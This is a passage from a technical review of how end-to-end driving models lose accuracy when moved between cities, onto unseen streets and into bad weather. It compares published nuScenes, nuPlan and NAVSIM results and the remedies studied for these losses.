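Ordinary fine-tuning on local data removed between a third and two-fifths of SparseDrive's error, but only 4% of VAD's. The 4% understates VAD's transfer loss, because *RoCA*'s own adaptation method, using the same target data, reduced VAD's error in Singapore to 0.946 metres. Using 0.946 metres as the reference slightly overstates the loss, because *RoCA*'s training also helps planners that haven't moved. It lowered VAD's error on the official test set from 0.91 to 0.76 metres.

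The Singapore-to-Boston rows need extra caution. *RoCA* reports the same numbers, to the third decimal, for all Boston test frames and for only those in which the car has to turn, so at least one set must be wrong.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports results by Singapore district for a SparseDrive model trained in Boston. The "after" columns below show the effect of test-time adaptation, in which the planner adjusts itself while driving.

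| Test district | L2 before (m) | L2 after (m) | Collisions before (%) | Collisions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

One-North and Queenstown have almost the same L2 error, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. Traffic keeps left in all three districts, so driving side alone can't explain the differences between them. The differences could come from the streets, traffic density or recording conditions, or from chance, since collisions are so rare.

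### Why the same move has several scores

Published figures for SparseDrive's L2 error after a move from Boston to Singapore differ, though they could all be correct. *RoCA* reports 0.904 metres in its main results and 0.70 metres in its appendix, while the study of test-time adaptation reports between 1.06 and 1.32 metres.

One cause is the way researchers average over time. A planned path usually has a point every half second for three seconds. Some researchers take the error at exactly one, two and three seconds and average the three values. Others first average all errors up to one second, up to two and up to three, and then average those. Suppose the error grows steadily by half a metre per second. The two methods give:

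At the end points: (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.00 m

With running averages: (0.375 + 0.625 + 0.875) / 3 ≈ 0.63 m

The second figure is lower because it includes the easy early part of the path three times. The test-time adaptation study contains a real example. On the official test set, SparseDrive's error was 1.13 metres at the end points, while another table in the same study has 0.62 metres. (The 0.62 is a score after adaptation, but on clean images adaptation improved errors by only 1.9% on average.)

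Researchers also differ in how they treat frames with missing or faulty data and in how finely they divide the ground when they check for collisions. *RoCA*'s main results use a standard procedure meant to remove these differences, while its appendix uses the older procedure that came with VAD. The choice of procedure can change which city looks harder to move to. VAD did worse in Singapore under the standard procedure (1.245 metres against 1.157 in Boston), but worse in Boston under the older one (0.86 against 0.78). The duplicated Boston numbers may be partly responsible, but either way these results don't show which city is harder.

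The papers also differ in training. *RoCA* trained its base planners for 48 passes over the data, while the test-time adaptation study trained SparseDrive for 100 passes in one stage and 10 in another. Comparing scores across papers therefore makes little sense, and it is safer to compare results within one table.

Collision rates need even more care, and the increase from 0.01% in Boston to 0.51% in Holland Village is better expressed as half a percentage point than as a 51-fold rise. Boston's rate is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true ratio lies between 34 and 102. The rate also reflects a tiny number of collisions. nuScenes has about 6,000 validation frames. If half of them are from Boston, a single plan that hits something at three seconds, but not at one or two, produces a rate of 0.033% at three seconds and 0.011% averaged over the three times. One such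 plan could account for Boston's whole score, and a second would cut the ratio in half.

Two other results show how noisy these collision rates are. The test-time adaptation study picked out the Singapore scenes with the most interaction between vehicles, which made up less than 5% of the test data. On these scenes, the Boston-trained planner had a collision rate of 1.15% with clean images, 0.51% with artificial fog and 0.19% with artificially changed brightness. Fog is unlikely to have made the planner safer. In *CityGen*, halving the real training data lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.350% to 0.333%, although its L2 error got worse.

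### How often a local planner fails too

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* compares a moved model with a local one trained on as much data, which is rare in this field. It uses 4,000 nine-second nuPlan scenarios from each city, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. The researchers trained one planner to copy human drivers in Boston and another to copy those in Singapore. Both planners receive the road layout and the true positions of nearby vehicles, so the study does not test perception. In the test, copies of the planner control all moving vehicles in a simulator, and a vehicle succeeds if it gets within two metres of its goal in time.

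In Singapore, the Boston-trained planner succeeded 42.3% of the time and the Singapore-trained one 55.5%, a transfer loss of about 13 points. The Singapore-trained planner still failed 44.5% of the time, more than three-quarters as often as the Boston-trained one (57.7%).

Most of those 44.5 points came from the local planner learning by imitation with only 3,200 examples, rather than from the difficulty of Singapore. A third planner, which practised in a simulated Singapore, succeeded in around 90% of cases. A local reference shows what local data achieves with a given method, so the remaining errors may reflect the method as much as the city.

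The mix of failures depended on the direction of transfer. The Boston-trained planner left the road in 36.0% of its attempts in Singapore and had a collision in 3.9%. For the Singapore-trained planner in Boston, the figures were 26.9% and 11.2%. The extra collisions in Boston may not all be due to vehicles keeping to the wrong side of the road, because Boston's traffic was also denser, which makes a vehicle that strays into another lane more likely to meet another vehicle. The density settings that the researchers fitted to the nuPlan data average about 0.81 vehicles per kilometre of lane in Boston and 0.45 in Singapore.

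### The other side of the road

In one Boston scenario from the same study, the Singapore-trained planner controls four vehicles on a curved road. One drifts left into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By 6.1 seconds, two vehicles have left the road. At the end, three of the four have collided and none has reached its goal. The planner had a correct map and correct positions throughout, so the failure came from its learned habit of keeping left. This is one chosen example and doesn't show how common the problem is. Other examples in the study involve narrow lanes and cluttered obstacles, which can cause trouble on either side of the road.

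If driving side were the main cause of the loss, the effect should be clearest in turns, because a right turn crosses oncoming traffic in Singapore but not in Boston. In *RoCA*'s Singapore results, the gap between the moved and the fine-tuned SparseDrive was 0.28 metres in turns, smaller than the 0.36 metres over all frames. For VAD, the gap was larger in turns, at 0.23 metres compared with 0.05 over all frames. These results don't settle the question, but they don't support the idea that driving side explains most of the loss for every planner.

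Switching sides of the road should affect perception less than planning, since a car looks much the same in either lane. It may still have some effect, because oncoming cars appear on the left in Boston and on the right in Singapore. A detector that has learned where objects usually are, as Malić and colleagues found with lidar detectors, may assign lower confidence to a car in an unusual place. Road markings are a bigger problem. A yellow line separates opposing traffic in Boston, but in Singapore yellow lines run along the kerb and restrict parking. A model that maps the road layout could therefore label the edge of the road as its centre.

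One way to isolate driving side is to mirror the training data. Boston traffic in a mirror keeps left, while everything else about the streets stays the same. If a planner trained on mirrored Boston data does better in Singapore than one trained on the original data, the improvement is due to driving side. For a point x metres ahead of the car and y metres to its left, and for a vehicle with heading θ, the change is:

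(x, y, θ) → (x, −y, −θ)

The engineer also has to swap the commands "turn left" and "turn right". With camera data, the engineer must flip each image and swap the images from the car's left and right cameras.

Mirroring corrects which lane to use, where oncoming cars come from and which turns cross their path. That covers nearly everything that depends on driving side for a planner that works from maps and positions. Mirroring camera images, however, also reverses the lettering on signs, number plates and the road surface, so a model that has to read signs would learn from text that doesn't appear on real roads. Arrows are less of a problem because they flip along with the turns they indicate.

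Mirroring Boston data doesn't reproduce Singapore's traffic rules either. Drivers in Massachusetts may generally turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it, but drivers in Singapore may turn left at a red light only where a sign allows it. Mirrored Boston data would contain many left turns at red lights that would be illegal in Singapore. The yellow lines would still have their American meaning, and the buildings, vehicles and traffic density would still be Boston's. Operators that take American robotaxis to London or Tokyo face the same problems with their existing recordings.

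### A smaller error with worse driving

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) took an existing planner that works from maps and object positions, fine-tuned a small add-on to it with data from three of nuPlan's four cities, and tested it in the fourth, holding out each city in turn. With Singapore held out, fine-tuning reduced the lateral offset there from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, a drop of 35%. The result had a standard deviation of 0.78 metres over three training runs.

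None of the fine-tuning data came from Singapore, so the three metres of improvement can't be due to new knowledge of its streets or of left-hand traffic. A good part of the original offset therefore had a cause other than a shortage of local data. The remaining 5.60 metres could be transfer loss, local difficulty or both. Comparing this planner with one whose fine-tuning data included Singapore would separate the two.

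Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. Lateral offset is the greatest sideways distance, over eight seconds, between the planned path and the line of the lane where the car started, so it does not directly measure error. A car that correctly turns into a side street and drives 20 metres along it has an offset of about 20 metres, while a car that never moves has an offset of zero.

The researchers also tested the planners' driving in nuPlan's simulator, where other vehicles react. Although fine-tuning had improved lateral offset, it lowered the planner's overall score in Singapore from 0.858 to 0.598 and its score for staying on the drivable area from 0.97 to 0.76. Scores fell in all four held-out cities, significantly in three.

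### What each remedy recovers

#### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation needs no recordings from the new city in advance. The version in the SparseDrive study changes only 7,680 of the planner's 86 million parameters, all of which scale or shift signals inside the network. After each frame it tries to reduce the sum of two quantities. One is the uncertainty of the perception outputs, which for a detection with confidence q is

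H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. The other is the squared distance between the car's current position and the position an earlier plan predicted for it. Reducing uncertainty alone could make the model confidently wrong, so the method keeps a change only if it also brings the earlier plan closer to what happened.

In the three Singapore districts, the method removed between 10% and 36% of the increase in L2 error over Boston. This calculation assumes that a perfect adaptation would lower the error in Singapore to Boston's 0.61 metres. If Singapore is harder for any planner, the method removed a larger share of the error caused by the transfer.

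A larger doubt is whether the method would work on the road. In a recording, the car's actual position comes from a human driver, so the planner learns at every step how a local human has just driven. A self-driving car would compare its plan with its own motion, which follows that plan. If it confidently kept to the wrong side of the road, its motion would match its prediction, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake. The researchers also tested the method in a simulator where the planner controls the car. Driving scores improved for all five models, but that test used noisy images, not a new city.

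Li and colleagues show that such methods can fail badly despite a low error. On maps of new areas in Japan, an older technique called TENT reached a lateral offset of only 3.37 metres by producing similar paths for very different scenes.

#### *RoCA*'s stored paths

*RoCA* gives the planner a library of human paths, in groups of 64 with a similar shape, such as slight left turns. Each path has a learned vector that represents the kind of situation it belongs to. For a new scene, the method picks a group and computes

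path = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ (W − w̄)

Here e is the vector for the new scene, B holds the vectors of the group, W holds the group's paths, and w̄ is their average. The function κ measures similarity. In effect, the method starts from the average path and adjusts it towards the paths from the scenes most like the new one. It also estimates the uncertainty of the result, which is high when no scene in the group is similar. The planner is then trained to match these estimated paths, with less weight on uncertain ones.

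Using *RoCA* only during training in Boston reduced SparseDrive's error in Singapore from 0.904 to 0.791 metres. Adapting the model on Singapore images without human driving paths lowered the error to 0.711 metres, which was about half the reduction achieved by ordinary fine-tuning with human paths. When *RoCA* also used human paths, the error fell to 0.492 metres.

It also needs less data. Using 15% of the Singapore training frames, chosen for their high uncertainty, it reached an error of 0.561 metres. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% barely helped, lowering the error from 0.904 to 0.891 metres while slightly raising the collision rate.

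Fine-tuning a model on a new place can worsen its performance in the old one. In their Japanese tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 scenes from a new area. Most methods that used only these scenes increased the lateral offsets in the four original areas by a total of 17 to 38 metres. When they mixed in 200 scenes from the original areas, the total increase was 0.9 metres.

#### Synthetic city styles

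CityGen generates images that combine a Singapore street with the look of Boston. It projects the lane lines and 3D boxes of a Singapore scene into each camera's view and uses them as a fixed outline. A vision-language model describes unlabelled Boston footage, and an image generator fills in the outline to match the description. Since the cars and lanes stay in place, the Singapore labels still fit. The driving models train on these images first and then on real Singapore images.

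Detection in Boston rose from 10.18 to 13.06 mAP, closing 46% of the gap to the model trained on both cities. The gap closed by 23% for segmentation and 35% for the L2 planning error. When the synthetic images were based on descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston, detection still reached 11.24 mAP, so over a third of the detection gain came from synthetic images in general. But the L2 error was then 1.169 metres, worse than with no synthetic images.

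The images show Boston's buildings and light, but the traffic in them still keeps left. A model can't learn Boston's road layout or driving side from them, which may be why segmentation recovered so little. In principle, one could mirror the outlines before generating the images. The generator would then draw the signs afresh, which should avoid reversed lettering.

#### Practice on the target map

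The planner that succeeded in around 90% of cases in Singapore used a method called NOMAD. It starts with the Boston-trained planner and a lane map of Singapore. A simulator places vehicles on the lanes at random and gives each one a goal further along the road. Copies of the planner control all of them and learn by trial and error. A vehicle gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. With these rewards alone, the planner could learn to reach its goals in ways no human would drive, so the method also penalises it for moving away from the original planner's behaviour:

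objective = reward − 0.08 × D(original planner ‖ new planner)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two planners differ in the probabilities they give to each possible action.

After a billion simulated steps, the best versions succeeded in 87% to 94% of the Singapore tests, up from 42%. They also drove more like local humans than the planner trained in Singapore did. The Singapore map was essential, because the same amount of practice on Boston streets helped much less in Singapore. Adding human recordings from Singapore added only a modest gain. In the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, failures fell from 63% to 14%. A lane map includes the direction of travel, so practising on it also corrects the side the vehicles drive on. In the scenario with the head-on collision, all four vehicles kept right and reached their goals.

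NOMAD uses no individual human paths from the target city, but the researchers estimated traffic density and speed limits from the nuPlan recordings. They argue that traffic sensors and posted limits could supply this information instead, and found that the method tolerates moderate errors in density. Incomplete maps are a more serious weakness, because they make kerbside parking and unmapped access areas too rare in the practice scenarios. The planner is also given the exact position of every nearby vehicle. On a real street in Singapore, it would depend on a perception model for those positions, and practice on a map does not improve that model.

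## When the test streets were already in the training data

When a driving model is moved to another city, its scores fall partly because the streets are new to it. The same would happen on unfamiliar streets in its home city. Standard tests mostly miss this effect because most of their recordings come from streets that also appear in the training data. On nuScenes, which was recorded in two cities, the scores of models that map the road layout fall by more than half on new streets in those same cities.

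Dataset makers usually divide their recordings by time, putting each drive entirely into either the training set or a test set so that the same van doesn't appear in the same position in both. That makes sense for detecting vehicles, which was the main purpose of nuScenes and Argoverse 2. But the recording cars covered small areas and kept returning to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reports that 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples in nuScenes lie within 5 metres of a training sample. (Researchers use the validation set while they develop a model and the test set for a final check.) In Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities, the shares are 45.0% and 41.9%. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving models, lie within 4 metres of a training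 scene.

Suppose a training drive passes a junction beside a church. Training teaches the network to output the labelled road layout for images of that junction, and it can learn to do so from the church as well as from the kerb. When a test drive reaches the same junction, the model can recognise the church and reproduce the layout it memorised, even if a lorry hides half the road. In a new city, it has no memorised layout to use and has to work out the layout from what the cameras show.

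A geographically disjoint split keeps test streets out of the training data by assigning whole areas, instead of drives, to training or testing. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* presents such a split for nuScenes, with areas drawn by hand and a similar mix of districts, weather and time of day in each set. It cuts drives in two where they cross a border. About 1% of the validation and test samples remained within 5 metres of a training sample, and removing every sample within 60 metres changed the scores by at most half a point.

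### Road layout on new streets

Models that draw the road layout as lines are scored with their own version of mAP. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line (the Chamfer distance) is below a threshold. The score averages the results across thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and across lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings.

MapTRv2, a widely used camera model of this kind, scored 61.5 on nuScenes's official validation set but 26.7 when trained and tested on the disjoint split. On the test sets, its score fell from 72.7 to 26.2. A version that also used lidar fell from 65.8 to 20.1, so better distance measurements did not make up for not having seen the streets in training. The loss was smaller on Argoverse 2, where the camera model fell from 65.3 to 55.2 on the test sets. Argoverse 2 covers about 17 square kilometres, compared with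 5 for nuScenes, and a model trained on more roads depends less on having seen the test streets.

These pairs of scores come from different test streets, so some of the drop could reflect harder streets. Another experiment in the same study is better evidence that the model was recalling streets from training. nuScenes has object labels for only two frames per second, but the map supplies road labels for every frame, so the researchers could train MapTRv2 on four times as many frames without adding any streets. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the official split, where test streets overlap with training streets, but by at most 0.7 points on the disjoint split.

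The overlap can also mislead engineers about which designs work. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an extra task raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the official split but did not raise it significantly on the disjoint split. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same across the two splits.

*MapTracker* (2024) reports that its model still found the road elements on new nuScenes streets but placed them inaccurately. The German-trained car detectors had failed in a similar way in America.

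### A forgotten place or an unfamiliar shape

A new street may differ from the training streets in the shape of its lanes and junctions, which would make it harder even for a model that never memorised anything. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, tried to separate the two effects. For every validation sample they measured the distance to the nearest training sample, and also how closely its road layout resembled the most similar layout anywhere in the training data. They then compared samples near a training sample with samples more than 5 metres from one, matched so that the layouts in both groups were equally familiar. Their measure of reliance on remembered places is

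(M_far − M_near) / M_near

where M is the median error in the predicted lines. For MapTRv2 this was 24.7% on nuScenes and 7.3% on Argoverse 2. For MapQR, a similar model, it was 57.1% and 13.9%.

MapTRv2's median error rose from 1.94 on the official nuScenes split to 4.07 on one disjoint split and 3.24 on another, both increases of far more than 24.7%. Remembering places therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But the 24.7% is probably too low, because the matching leaves out many of the cases in which recall helps most. When a car returns to the same spot facing the same way, the layout around it is almost identical, and few distant samples can match that.

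Hubbertz and colleagues also divided Argoverse 2 by road shape, making the test layouts as unlike the training layouts as possible. MapTRv2 scored 34.1 on this split, compared with 49.5 and 57.6 on two geographic splits and 64.0 on the official one. Unfamiliar road shapes can thus lower scores more than unfamiliar streets do. The score for new streets also depends on which streets the researchers held out, since the two geographic splits differed by eight points.

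The disjoint nuScenes streets do not seem to be unusually hard. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which describes a model that combines aerial images with the car's own sensors, divides the official validation set into areas that the training drives covered and areas that they did not. Only 724 of the 6,019 samples fell outside the covered areas. The model scored 54.0 on those samples, close to the 54.7 it reached on the disjoint split.

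### Vehicles and planned paths

SparseDrive, the end-to-end model from the Boston and Singapore tests, detects objects, maps the road and plans a path. Poh and colleagues trained and tested it on both nuScenes splits.

| SparseDrive on nuScenes | Official split | Disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout, mAP (0 to 100) | 55.1 | 22.3 |
| Object detection, mAP (0 to 1) | 0.418 | 0.328 |
| Planning, L2 error in metres | 0.61 | 0.76 |
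| Planning, collision rate in % | 0.08 | 0.79 |

SparseDrive's detection score fell by more than a fifth on the disjoint test streets, which is surprising. According to *Polymap* (2025), street overlap does not affect object detection, because different objects appear on the same road at different times. However, parked cars, barriers and traffic cones may stay in place from one drive to the next, and a familiar background may make a car easier to detect. The disjoint test streets may also contain objects that are harder to detect. Nobody has tested both versions of SparseDrive on the same scenes, so the cause is unknown.

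The collision rate three seconds ahead rose from 0.18% to 1.47%. With about 6,000 frames in each test, that is an increase from roughly 11 colliding plans to 88. Collision rates on nuScenes are often too low to interpret, but this increase is larger than most. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same situation, so the 88 could still come from a small number of drives.

### Two planners, one set of unseen scenes

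Poh and colleagues designed their NAVSIMv1 experiment to remove the difference between test sets. NAVSIMv1 uses recordings from nuPlan's four cities. A planner receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Its score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100:

PDMS = 100 × (no collision) × (on the road) × (average of safety margin, progress and comfort)

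The average is weighted, and the safety margin is the time left before a possible collision. The first two terms multiply everything else, so a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero even if it is good in every other way.

The researchers trained each planner twice, once on the original training set and once on a disjoint set of nearly the same size that left out the areas containing the test scenes. They then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which were in either training set. Drives in the original training set had passed within 5 metres of 6,769 of these scenes, in the same direction. The other 1,172 were in places new to both versions.

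DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while LTF and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives the car's own motion and no sensor data, so it cannot recognise a place. Any drop in its score must come from other differences between the training sets, such as the disjoint set's larger share of Singapore scenes.

| Planner | Original training | Disjoint training | Loss | Loss where a training drive passed | Loss elsewhere |
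|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are strong evidence that the planners memorized places. If the original training set had simply improved their driving in general, its advantage would have appeared everywhere. LTF's negative value comes from about ten Singapore drives by one vehicle, and without them it is −0.2.

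Testing each version on its own test set would have changed the results. DiffusionDrive would have lost only 2.1 points, and Ego-MLP would have gained 2.3. The two test sets contain different mixtures of cities; Las Vegas supplies 33.5% of the original set and 55.6% of the disjoint one. The nuScenes comparisons above don't correct for such differences, so the exact size of their effects is less certain.

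Most of the loss came from plans that scored zero. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Some of these plans only just left the drivable area. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, a path a few decimetres further left crossed the edge and reduced the score from 98 to 0. But departures of more than half a metre accounted for almost half of DiffusionDrive's loss, while smaller ones accounted for about half of DrivoR's.

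Another comparison shows how much it helps to have trained on a place. On scenes that only the original version had trained on, DiffusionDrive's advantage was about 7 points, practically the same as on new scenes from places in its training data.

### Road beyond the cameras' view

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, a task added to help with training. About 65% of the map area lies outside every camera image or behind an obstacle. A model can infer some of this hidden area because roads usually continue past the edge of an image, but it should be less accurate there than in the visible area. These are the IoU scores for road area.

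| Planner and training | Visible road | Road out of view |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original | 0.659 | 0.654 |
| DiffusionDrive, disjoint | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| LTF, original | 0.634 | 0.594 |
| LTF, disjoint | 0.538 | 0.396 |

With the original training set, both planners drew hidden road almost as well as visible road. Neither could have relied on earlier views of the hidden road, because both use data from a single moment. LTF is the clearer case, since DiffusionDrive's lidar may reach some of the ground that the cameras miss. On lane centre lines, a finer detail, the original LTF scored slightly higher out of view (0.263) than in view (0.245), while the disjoint version scored lower out of view (0.073) than in view (0.106).

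The original versions also reproduced mistakes in the labels. In one scene, the human-made map leaves out some drivable ground. The original versions left it out too, while the disjoint versions drew it. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* has a similar example from nuScenes, in which a model trained on the disjoint split found lane dividers visible in the images but missing from the labels. A model can draw a hidden kerb correctly by guessing well, but good guessing doesn't easily explain why it would make the same mistake as the labels.

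Poh and colleagues tested whether removing the map task, which rewards a planner for reproducing a map during training, would reduce the loss. They did one training run per version. DiffusionDrive's loss barely changed, from 5.6 points to 5.5, and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a map task, still lost 3.4. The planners evidently learn places from the recorded paths and images alone.

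### The dispute over Pittsburgh

A slightly earlier study, *Driving on Memory* (2026), reached a different conclusion about memory. Löwens, Funke and Condurache replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored ones. They ran DrivoR's image encoder over the training drives and saved a compressed summary of each frame with its position and heading. At test time, the modified planner received up to ten summaries from training drives within 20 metres of the car, plus the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left". Most of those drives were recorded weeks before or after the test scene, so they contained no information about the current traffic.

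This planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 for DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories. With only one stored summary per scene, it still scored 89.8. The car's speed and acceleration often show that the human driver has already begun to brake, and continuing to brake while staying on the road is usually enough for the next four seconds. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense.

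Planning from memories worked much less well on Bench2Drive, a simulator where the car starts from a standstill and drives much longer routes among vehicles that interfere with it. The planner with memories scored 34.7 there, while the one with cameras scored 61.0.

These results show that a planner can do well on NAVSIM if it has information about the place. They don't show whether the ordinary DrivoR gets the road layout from its cameras, as intended, or from its training data. To find out, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested DrivoR there on NAVSIMv2. Its combined score over the benchmark's two stages, the first using recorded scenes and the second using images re-rendered from positions off the recorded path, rose slightly from 39.0 to 42.7. When they held out two simulated towns in Bench2Drive, its score was also no lower (61.2 against 61.0). They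 concluded that memorised geography is an unlikely "primary explanation" of DrivoR's performance.

Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and LTF, using only recorded scenes. On NAVSIMv1, DiffusionDrive lost 10.8 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost 10.6, while both lost less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded first stage of NAVSIMv2, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points and LTF lost 15.9.

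The two experiments use different planners and different tests. A recorded scene puts the car on a path that earlier drives may have followed almost exactly, which is where recall should help most. A re-rendered scene moves the car off that path, so the memorized view fits less well. Poh and colleagues ran no planner on the re-rendered stage and did not repeat the Pittsburgh test with DrivoR. Their results therefore can't show that DrivoR's NAVSIMv2 score depends on memory.

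The experiment with the disjoint training set provides evidence that DrivoR remembers Pittsburgh in recorded scenes. DrivoR lost 9.1 points at places in Pittsburgh that the original training drives had passed, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 13.0. Its combined NAVSIMv2 score didn't fall at all, which is harder to explain because that score includes the recorded stage. Chance may be part of the explanation, since the recorded stage has only 174 Pittsburgh scenes from 19 drives, and the interval around DiffusionDrive's loss of 19.4 points runs from 12.0 to 28.9. Separate recorded-stage scores for DrivoR, with and without Pittsburgh in training, would do much to settle the question.

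The disagreement is also smaller than it looks because of the word "primary". Memory can inflate a score by several points without being the main reason it is high. DrivoR scored 89.7 on NAVSIMv1 without remembered streets, more than DiffusionDrive scored with them.

### A new street or a new city

A comparison between a moved model and a local one can contain both kinds of loss. If the local model trained on the test streets, its score is too high as a reference for new places, and the gap has two parts:

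familiar − moved = (familiar − new street) + (new street − moved)

The "familiar" score comes from a model trained in the target city, including on the test streets. The "new street" score comes from a model trained only on the city's other streets, and the "moved" score from a model trained elsewhere. Only the difference between "new street" and "moved" is the loss in score due to the new city.

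*Localization Is All You Evaluate* provides rough values for all three terms, using MapTRv2.

| MapTRv2, mAP | Official test | New streets, same cities | New cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, new streets account for 46.5 of the 51.3 points lost. For the last column, the researchers held out one or two Singapore districts at a time and kept Boston and the rest of Singapore in the training data, so it doesn't test a new city. On Argoverse 2 they held out whole cities, and the loss of nearly 20 points splits almost evenly between new streets and new cities. Scores ranged from 40.5 to 48.8 depending on which cities were held out. All of them are American, so a move abroad could lower scores more. The three columns also use different test streets, so the split is approximate.

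The Pittsburgh results allow a similar comparison for planners. When the disjoint training set left out the test streets but included other parts of Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive's score fell by 16.1 points and LTF's by 7.7 at places the original training drives had passed. When the training data left out the whole city, their scores on the original test set fell by 10.8 and 10.6 points. For each planner, the intervals around the two drops overlap. The scenes differ, but there is no clear sign that removing the rest of the city lowered scores more than removing the test streets alone.

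The move from Boston to Singapore looks different, as new streets might explain between a fifth and a third of the increase in SparseDrive's L2 error. The error rose by 0.15 metres on new streets in one study, while in another the Boston-trained version's error was 0.45 to 0.71 metres higher in Singapore than in Boston. This estimate is rough because the two studies trained SparseDrive differently and may not average its errors in the same way. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* describes the Singapore test without mentioning whether Boston's test streets were kept out of the training data. If the model had trained on those streets, its Boston error is too low and the increase too large.

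Researchers could measure both parts properly by testing all three kinds of model on the same scenes. Poh and colleagues trained all three for Pittsburgh but reported their scores on different sets of scenes. The training sets would also need to be similar in size and variety, because removing a city's data removes examples of unusual roads.

Mapping researchers have begun to separate training areas from test areas. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the disjoint nuScenes split by default. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset with separate training, validation and test areas, and withholds the test maps so that nobody can train on them. For end-to-end driving, however, it adds 55 scenarios to the validation set from areas that overlap with the training and validation sets. The NAVSIM results suggest that planners need this separation too, at least if the score is meant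 to predict driving on streets the car has no pre-built map of.

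## Rain, fog, snow and darkness: models moved between climates

A driving model can lose accuracy even on the streets where it was trained, because weather and darkness change what its sensors receive. HRNet, a camera network that labels every pixel of an image, scored 80.4 on the clear daytime images of Cityscapes, its training dataset, but 35.3 on images of Swiss roads in bad weather or at night. After training on Swiss images of the same kind, it scored 75.0. Most of the loss therefore came from a lack of suitable training images. But weather can also keep information from reaching a sensor, and more training can't restore that information.

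### What each sensor loses

Fog lowers the contrast of camera images because its droplets scatter light from the scene away from the camera and scatter other light into it. Rain leaves drops on the lens or windscreen that blur parts of the image, and wet roads reflect headlights. At night, much of the scene is too dark to make out, and oncoming headlights cause glare. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings, by how much is visible in the camera images. In nine of them, snow, rain or fog obscures the whole image and no objects are visible.

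*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists several problems that bad weather causes for lidar at once, namely weaker pulses, false echoes and fewer points on each object. Droplets and snowflakes scatter the pulse on its way out and back, and some of the scattered light returns to the sensor as if from a solid object. Rain also leaves a film of water on cars and roads, which acts partly as a mirror and reflects more of the pulse away from the sensor.

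A simple formula shows how strongly fog weakens a lidar echo. Visibility is roughly the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 2%. With a visibility of 100 metres, the attenuation σ is

σ = ln(50) / 100 ≈ 0.039 per metre

A pulse that reflects off a car 50 metres away travels 100 metres through the fog, so the share of the echo that survives is

e^(−2 × 0.039 × 50) ≈ 0.02

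The echo is about 2% as strong as it would be in clear air. The figure would be 14% for an echo from 25 metres and 0.3% for one from 75 metres. These figures are approximate, because the formula describes visible light and most car lidars use near-infrared. The formula also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. *Fog-FWL* (2026), which presents lidar recordings in real fog, notes that models with this assumption can't represent a patch of fog in front of one object.

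Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Rain and snow also weaken them much less than they weaken light. But radar has coarse resolution. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) note in *RADE-Net* that the usual processing leaves very few points on each object, especially on pedestrians and cyclists. Their radar-only detector uses more of the raw signal, and it outperformed several lidar detectors in bad weather on the K-Radar dataset.

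Snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs, so road and pavement look alike, and ploughed snow narrows the street. Radar is little help here because it doesn't detect painted lines.

### The same roads in clear and bad weather

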